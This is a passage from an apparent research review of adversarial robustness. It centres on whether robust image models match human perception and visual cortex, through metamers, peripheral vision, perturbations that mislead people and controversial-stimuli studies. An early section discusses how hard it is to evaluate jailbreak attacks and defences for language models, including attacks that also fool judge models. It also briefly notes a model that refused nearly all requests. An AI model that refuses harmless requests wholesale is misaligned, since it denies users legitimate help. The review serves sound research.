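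*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs robust training too, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses richer text than class names to guide the training of the image encoder. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) goes beyond norm-ball perturbations and tests vision-language models on classification, segmentation and question answering under natural variation. It concludes that image encoders need defences that generalise better.

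### Is robustness still well defined?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that the move to language models has made progress in robustness research less likely. Tests of image classifiers could limit perturbations to a ball of radius 8/255 and count wrong labels. With language models, researchers usually place no limit on the attacker's input, and an attack succeeds if the model produces something "harmful", which is partly a matter of judgement. It is also unclear which attacks should count, since a model that repeats a user's harmful text on request has revealed nothing new.

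These vague goals also make defences harder to build and test. Automated searches over tokens still find weaker attacks than people do, so a developer cannot train against anything close to the worst case. Rando and colleagues include latent adversarial training among the defences whose security nobody can quantify. Evaluations often use another language model as a judge, which may count any reply other than a refusal as harmful, or the attack may also work on the judge. A defence that uses a similar judge internally will score well even where both judges are wrong. Commercial services also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

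Rando and colleagues also report opposing views. Some researchers think the problems are harder because they are real security problems, while norm balls were a toy problem. Others consider jailbreaks simpler than adversarial images, since a model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context rather than choose correctly among many classes. A third view is that combining several imperfect defences may make a system safe enough.

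The second view leaves out harmless requests. A model that refuses everything never misbehaves, but it is useless. The R2D2 model came close to refusing everything when requests were in the wrong grammatical style. A useful model has to notice when a small change makes a request harmless, so the problem of choosing the perturbation set remains. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding study narrower problems with formal definitions, like those norm balls once provided. The synonym and antonym tests are such problems, and people can check their labels.

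### Evidence about human-like features

None of these papers on language and vision-language models reports that robust training made features easier for people to recognise or brought a model's judgements closer to human ones. Fu and Wang cite a 2025 finding that adversarially pretrained transformers rely more on robust features, but "robust" there means that the features survive perturbations, whether or not people use them. Dyrmishi and colleagues collected human judgements of altered texts, but not of what robust models had learned from them.

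Image encoders would be straightforward to test. Researchers could search for an image that matches a given FARE embedding, as Engstrom and colleagues did with robust classifiers, and ask people what it shows. People cannot view a gradient in a language model's embedding space as a picture, so for language models it would be more practical to give people and models the same rewritten sentences and compare which changes alter their answers.

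## Tests of robust models against human observers and visual cortex, 2019 to 2026

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues objected in 2020 that most of the evidence for human-like robust features came from pictures that researchers had judged themselves. Several groups have since tested robust models against recruited observers, and others have compared them with recordings from monkey visual cortex. Robust models usually do better than standard ones in these tests. But when Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which robust models disagree, they found that the models still categorise many images differently from people.

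### Model metamers

Vision scientists call two lights metamers if they differ physically but look the same to a person. A model metamer of a photograph is a different image that produces nearly the same activations in some layer of a network. Engstrom and colleagues made such images when they inverted representations. If a network discards only the information that people discard, people should see the same thing in both images.

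In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), Feather, Durango and colleagues asked people to label metamers of ordinary networks. According to Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues' *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021), the later layers shared no invariances with people, while the earlier layers matched people somewhat better. Reznik and colleagues cite a later paper by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), as evidence that images optimised for adversarially trained networks have effects that carry over to people. The 2023 paper also found that people tended to recognise a model's metamers when other models did. A metamer that people cannot recognise therefore often reflects an invariance peculiar to one model.

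Nanda and colleagues compared robust and standard networks by making metamers for 100 photographs per network, matched at the second-to-last layer. They recruited three people online for each survey. In one test, people saw a metamer and chose whether it looked more like the photograph or the noise the search had started from. In the other, they matched metamers to three photographs, and guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

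| Dataset | Network | Training | Chose the photograph | Matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Robust | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Standard | 0.2% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | Robust | 38.8% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | Standard | 0.2% | 33.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Robust | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Standard | 5.3% | 38.4% |

This kind of evidence was missing in 2020, and it clearly favours robust training. But robust accuracy alone does not determine the result. The two robust CIFAR-10 networks in the table have similar robust accuracy, 50.9% for ResNet-18 and 48.4% for VGG-16, yet people found VGG-16's metamers much less like the photographs than ResNet-18's.

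Both tests are also lenient, because a metamer only has to look more like the right photograph than like noise or two other photographs. Nanda and colleagues made the matching harder by using three similar photographs, and people still matched 97.1% of the robust ResNet-50's metamers correctly. This is good evidence that the metamers keep a fair amount of detail, but they could still differ visibly from the originals.

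### How the search affects the result

Each photograph has a huge number of metamers, and a search returns only one of them. Nanda and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions because they had searched in different ways. They wrote the search in a general form, where x₀ is the photograph:

min over x of ‖R(x) − R(x₀)‖₂ / ‖R(x₀)‖₂ + λP(x)

The first term makes the representations match, and P(x) determines which metamers the search favours. The surveys used P = 0. Interpretability researchers often choose a P that penalises fine-grained patterns, which makes the result look more natural. Nanda and colleagues also tried setting P to minus the LPIPS distance between x and the photograph, so that the search favours metamers that differ from the photograph as much as possible.

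They used LPIPS instead of people to judge the results, counting a metamer as aligned if it was closer to the photograph than to the starting noise. For the robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet, alignment fell from 51% in the plain search to 14% in the search for dissimilar metamers. For the robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it fell from 63% to 0.3%. Penalising fine-grained patterns raised alignment for standard networks, from 0% to 21% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

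The very low scores are less certain than they look, because LPIPS both guided the search and scored its results. Kettunen and colleagues had shown that attacks can make LPIPS distances badly wrong, so some of these metamers may look more like the photograph to people than their scores suggest. In the plain search, the robust ResNet-50 also scored much lower with LPIPS (about 54%) than with human observers (99.5%), although both measures ranked the networks in much the same order. The example images in Nanda and colleagues' paper look nothing like the photographs, which suggests that the failures are at least partly real.

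A robust network can therefore share many invariances with people and still have others that people lack. An ordinary search mostly finds the shared ones. Nanda and colleagues preferred the ordinary search for comparing models because almost all models looked equally bad in the worst case.

They also used LPIPS to compare training methods. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning with adversarial alterations scored best. Contrastive learning trains a network, without labels, to give altered copies of the same image similar representations. Strong hand-made alterations such as blur and colour changes did not help standard classifiers. This suggests that human-like invariances depend on adversarial alterations during training but do not require class labels.

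### Peripheral vision

A robust network's metamers can still look quite different from the original photographs when a person looks straight at them. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) tested whether the difference disappears in peripheral vision. According to an influential theory, peripheral vision keeps a statistical summary of the texture in each region but loses the exact arrangement of details. Harrington and Deza suspected that robust networks discard similar information.

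They made metamers of about 900 photographs with the robust and standard ResNet-50 networks from the 2019 experiments. For comparison, they also made "texforms", images from an existing model of peripheral vision. Twelve people completed two tasks while looking at the centre of the screen:

- **Finding the odd one out.** Three images appeared in the periphery one after another, for 100 milliseconds each. Guessing would give 33%.
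- **Matching.** One image appeared at the centre for 100 milliseconds, followed by two in the periphery, and the participant chose the one that matched it. Guessing would give 50%.

People distinguished the standard network's metamers from the photographs almost perfectly at every distance from the centre. With the robust network's metamers, they did worse the farther the images were from the centre, and performed close to chance slightly beyond 30 degrees, or about four and a half times the 6.67-degree width of each image. Results for the texforms followed a similar curve.

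The difference between robust and standard networks is clear, but the resemblance to peripheral vision could have simpler explanations. The standard network's metamers look nothing like the photographs, so people should be able to tell the two apart anywhere in the visual field. Any image that preserves the coarse layout of a photograph becomes harder to distinguish from it in the periphery. Harrington and Deza also gave the texforms about the same overall distortion as the robust network's metamers, which partly explains why the two curves are so close. Participants only had to tell images apart, so the experiment does not show that they would have categorized the images as the network did.

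### Small changes that alter what people report

If robust networks use human-like features, changes that mislead them should also mislead people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this by showing people images altered to mislead ResNet-50 networks. One network was trained normally, and the others were trained adversarially in ℓ2 balls of radius 1, 3 or 10. Online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or insect.

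The attacks had ℓ2 sizes of up to 30. People are known to tolerate random changes of this size, and researchers had generally assumed that they tolerate all changes this small. An image had 150,528 pixel values, so a change of size 30 has a root-mean-square value of

30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. Such a change can be clearly visible. At the training radius of 3, the figure is only 2 steps.

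Attacks on the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. After attacks of size 30 on the network trained at radius 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. But someone guessing among nine categories would miss the original 89% of the time, so this result alone could mean that the images had become unrecognisable.

A second experiment ruled this out as the main explanation. Gaziv and colleagues optimised each change so that the network would classify the image as a specific other category, and people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the optimised changes disrupted people's answers, so the disruption was not just an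 effect of very short exposure.

The method also worked on starting images unlike the training photographs. People chose the intended category 55% of the time when the starting images were pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% when they were noise, although the images made from noise often looked unconvincing. Gaziv and colleagues also aimed for two categories at once and often produced images in which people recognised features of both.

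People typically tolerated changes about twice as large as a second robust network did before making errors at the same rate. Networks trained at radius 1 were less effective for guiding attacks than those trained at radius 3, and training at radius 10 made the attacks less disruptive to people relative to their size.

### Support for the conclusion, trouble for the premise

Gaziv and colleagues' results support the conclusion of the 2019 argument for robust training as a prior. Without any human data, a network was used to alter a photograph of a dog so that it looked like a bird to people, which would be possible only if the network used some of the same features as people do.

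The same results weaken the premise that people ignore every change in the perturbation set. At radius 30, the premise is false for most of the photographs tested. A network robust at that radius would have to label images "dog" that most people put in another category, which is the invariance-based error that Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits. People had already assigned some attacked CIFAR-10 images to a different category at the standard ℓ∞ radius.

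Human perception could still be stable to changes within a radius of 3, because Gaziv and colleagues report the strong effects at sizes well above the one used in training. But their experiments leave much less reason to assume so. Earlier evidence of stability came from random changes and from attacks on standard networks, and neither kind of change was chosen to mislead people.

A robust network predicts which image changes affect people better than a non-robust one does, but it is probably not the best possible model for this. Better models of human vision might find smaller changes that affect people, so the smallest size at which the robust network's attacks work on people is only an upper bound on the size of change that people can always ignore.

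### Recordings from visual cortex

Neuroscientists have compared robust networks with the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Gaziv and colleagues summarise the results up to 2023. For ordinary photographs, the activations of robust networks match neural activity recorded in monkeys more closely than those of standard networks do. Recording sites in the cortex are also about as sensitive to small adversarial changes as single units in the corresponding layers of robust networks. The robust networks predicted which very small changes would have an unexpectedly strong effect on a site.

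*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) compares robust networks with the brain. Like the experiments with human observers, this comparison is informative about both networks and biological vision. Robust networks are more brain-like than standard ones partly because the brain's own cells are less stable than researchers had assumed.

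Later studies used networks to design images that change neural activity. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) did so in monkeys. *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex* (2026) found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neural responses than non-robust ones. A related 2026 study of hearing used sounds on which robust and non-robust networks disagree, and found that robust networks predict activity in human auditory cortex substantially better.

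Reznik and colleagues caution that such control requires only a partial match between network and brain. To raise a cell's response, a network has to predict which changes to an image will raise it. The network's boundary between two categories can still differ from the animal's, so these recordings do not show whether robust networks and primates categorise images in the same way.

### Straighter representations of video

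Robust networks share another property with human vision. Earlier research had found that people represent a video along a straighter path than its pixels follow. If xₜ is the representation of frame t, the curvature at that frame is the angle between two successive steps:

angle between (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) and (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)

In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues measured curvature in many networks by averaging this angle over videos. Adversarially trained classifiers had lower curvature than comparable standard ones, and most had straighter representations than the pixels. Their predictions also fluctuated less from frame to frame. The effect did not extend to networks that outline objects or predict the next frame.

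Robust classifiers may produce straighter paths simply because they react less to noise. If every frame of a video were independent noise, each step would tend to undo part of the previous one, and the average angle between successive steps would be about 120 degrees. A network that responds strongly to slight noise in a real video should therefore produce a more curved path. But networks built to withstand blur, noise and other common corruptions did not straighten videos in this way, so general resistance to noise is probably not the whole explanation. Two systems can also both produce straight paths while representing a video very differently.

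### Correlations across many models

In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, presented at a 2025 workshop, Feng, Linsley and colleagues examined a large collection of models to see whether the more robust ones were also more human-like. They found the smallest image change that altered each model's answer, then measured how concentrated that change was on the pixels people rely on to recognise the object. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tolerated larger changes, but the changes were less concentrated on those pixels.

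Greater tolerance therefore does not guarantee human-like features. Adversarial training improved both measurements, so this is not evidence against it. Harmonization, another method previously reported to bring networks closer to human vision, also improved both, and harmonized models kept their ImageNet accuracy, unlike adversarially trained ones.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) made a broader comparison in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, using Brain-Score, a collection of benchmarks that compare networks with biological vision. They began with 118 models. The version that Hoak and colleagues published in January 2026 used 144 models and 105 benchmarks in three groups. Neural benchmarks compare activations with brain recordings, behavioural ones compare answers and errors with those of people, and engineering ones measure accuracy on tasks such as recognising distorted images. Hoak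 and colleagues measured robust accuracy by attacking each model with AutoAttack. For each group, the table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy is explained by a linear fit to the average benchmark score.

| Benchmarks | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

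Average alignment is a poor guide to robustness, especially under the strongest attack. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. Robust models tended to match recordings of how the brain's second visual area responds to texture, and they were more likely to classify by shape when an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. But many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy under the stronger attacks.

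The 105 benchmarks and three attack strengths give 315 correlations. If all the true correlations were zero, about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the individual results need confirmation on other models. In a two-dimensional map of the benchmark scores, the robust models formed a tight cluster while the non-robust models were scattered. Hoak and colleagues take this as a sign that a particular kind of alignment leads to robustness, but the robust models could also have clustered because they were trained similarly.

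These correlations are weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training. Only some of the 144 models were adversarially trained, and even the strongest attack was a quarter of the standard ImageNet size, so much of the variation probably comes from differences between ordinary networks under very weak attacks. A fairer test would train the same architecture with and without adversarial perturbations and compare the two models on each benchmark.

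### Controversial stimuli

A controversial stimulus is an image optimised so that two models confidently give it different labels. A person who accepts one label therefore disagrees with the other model. In *Controversial stimuli* (2020), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte tested models this way on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 classes, changing the pixels directly. When a robust model disagreed with a non-robust one, people tended to agree with the robust model.

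The images on which two robust models disagreed were often unrecognisable, as were most of the high-confidence images that Salvatore and colleagues later generated from noise. These images show that a model can be confident when no object is visible, but they are a poor test of where it places the boundary between two categories. Classifiers are trained only to tell objects apart, not to reject images that contain none.

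Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among images that BigGAN can generate. They used four classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, and eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship.

1. Choose two models f and g, and assign a different class to each, such as lion (A) to f and race car (B) to g.
2. Describe an image by 130 numbers. BigGAN takes 128 of them as its random input, and the other two set the mixture of the two classes.
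3. Calculate −log f(A|x) − log g(B|x) for the generated image x, where f(A|x) is the probability that f gives to class A. If both models give their assigned class a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.1, it is 2.31, so a low value requires both to be confident.
4. Try 22 sets of numbers, move the search towards the better ones, and repeat for up to 500 rounds. This needs no gradients, so a model that masks its gradients cannot mislead the search.
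5. Run the search eight times and keep the three most controversial images, judged by the less confident of the two models.

With six pairs of models and 56 ordered pairs of classes, this produced 1,008 images. For a few combinations, Reznik and colleagues needed extra searches to find three suitable images. Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 images, giving ten judgements per image. They chose between the two assigned classes and rated their answers as certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the labels came from two disagreeing models.

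| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Agreement with people | Graded agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% | 0.074 |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% | 0.021 |

Each model's agreement figure covers only the images made with that model. For comparison, Reznik and colleagues predicted each person's answer from the majority answer of the nine other people who saw the image. These predictions were right 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people saw much the same things in the images.

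### Why the average is 50%

The comparison between about 50% and about 86% is less informative than it seems, because the two models always disagree on which of the two labels fits better. Every answer a person gives therefore agrees with exactly one model, so average agreement over the two models is 50% on every image, whatever people answer. The four figures in the table average 50.0%, as expected.

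Reznik and colleagues point out that an individual model could score above or below 50%. They simulated observers who judge images as one of the models does, with a realistic amount of disagreement between individuals. That model agreed with the observers on 85.5% to 87.9% of answers on its own images. If one real model had reached 86% against each of its three rivals, each rival would have scored 14% against it. Assuming the rivals did equally well against each other, each would have averaged about 38% overall.

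None of the four models is therefore clearly closer to people than the others, but the result does not show how far they all are from people, because four equally good models would each score about 50% on images chosen because the models disagree on them. The same applies to the images on which all ten people agreed, where the models scored 45.3% to 54.5%, and to the answers people were certain about, where the models scored 48.0% to 52.6%.

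The existence of the images is stronger evidence. When ten people all see a lion and one of the models confidently labels the image "race car", that model is wrong by human standards. If the models' class boundaries matched those of people, the search could hardly have found many such images.

The graded score is also not bound by the 50% constraint, because it accounts for confidence. It runs from −1 to 1, and unrelated judgements score near zero. It ranks a model's preferences and a person's answers separately by strength. Agreement raises the score and disagreement lowers it, with more weight on images where both are confident. A model that agrees with a person only 50% of the time can therefore score above zero if it is more confident when they agree. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L scored significantly above zero, but all four models scored far below the level at which people predict each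 other.

### Models that took no part in the search

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust ImageNet models from RobustBench. The images had not been optimised to mislead these models, so their average agreement with people was not constrained to be 50%. Their agreement with individual people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, with a mean of 67.3%. Two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time.

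This is the fairest comparison in the study because it treats each model as one more observer. Guessing gives 50% agreement, so the models got about 55% of the way from guessing to the typical agreement among people. The gap of 14 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0. Each of the four original models agreed with people more often on images made with the other three (64.6% to 72.0% of the time) than on its own. Much of the disagreement on a model's own images was therefore specific to that model, which fits the earlier findings on metamers.

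The selection of images may still exaggerate the gap. At least one robust model gets each image wrong, and the other models may share some of its errors. A rough calculation suggests that they do. The models' average agreement of 67.3% with individual people implies that a model matched the majority of people on about 73% of images. If models made their errors independently, two of them would agree on about 60% of images, but they actually agreed on 67.2%. There was no comparable selection for images that divide people.

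More robust models were not more human-like in this test. Across the 17 models, the correlations of agreement with size, ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With so few models, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to reach the usual significance threshold, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship. Differences in the models' architecture and training data could also have hidden an effect of robustness.

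The study shows that adversarial training is not enough to make a model categorise images as people do, but because it included no standard networks, it does not show how much the training helps. Results from 2020 on smaller datasets suggest that a standard network might agree with people less than 67.3% of the time on the same images.

All the models in the study were adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations with a radius of 4/255. This training constrains a model only close to its training photographs, but the search could reach any image BigGAN can produce, including ones much further away. The results therefore concern norm-ball robustness, and nobody has run the same test on models trained with perceptual distances, rotations or learned generators.
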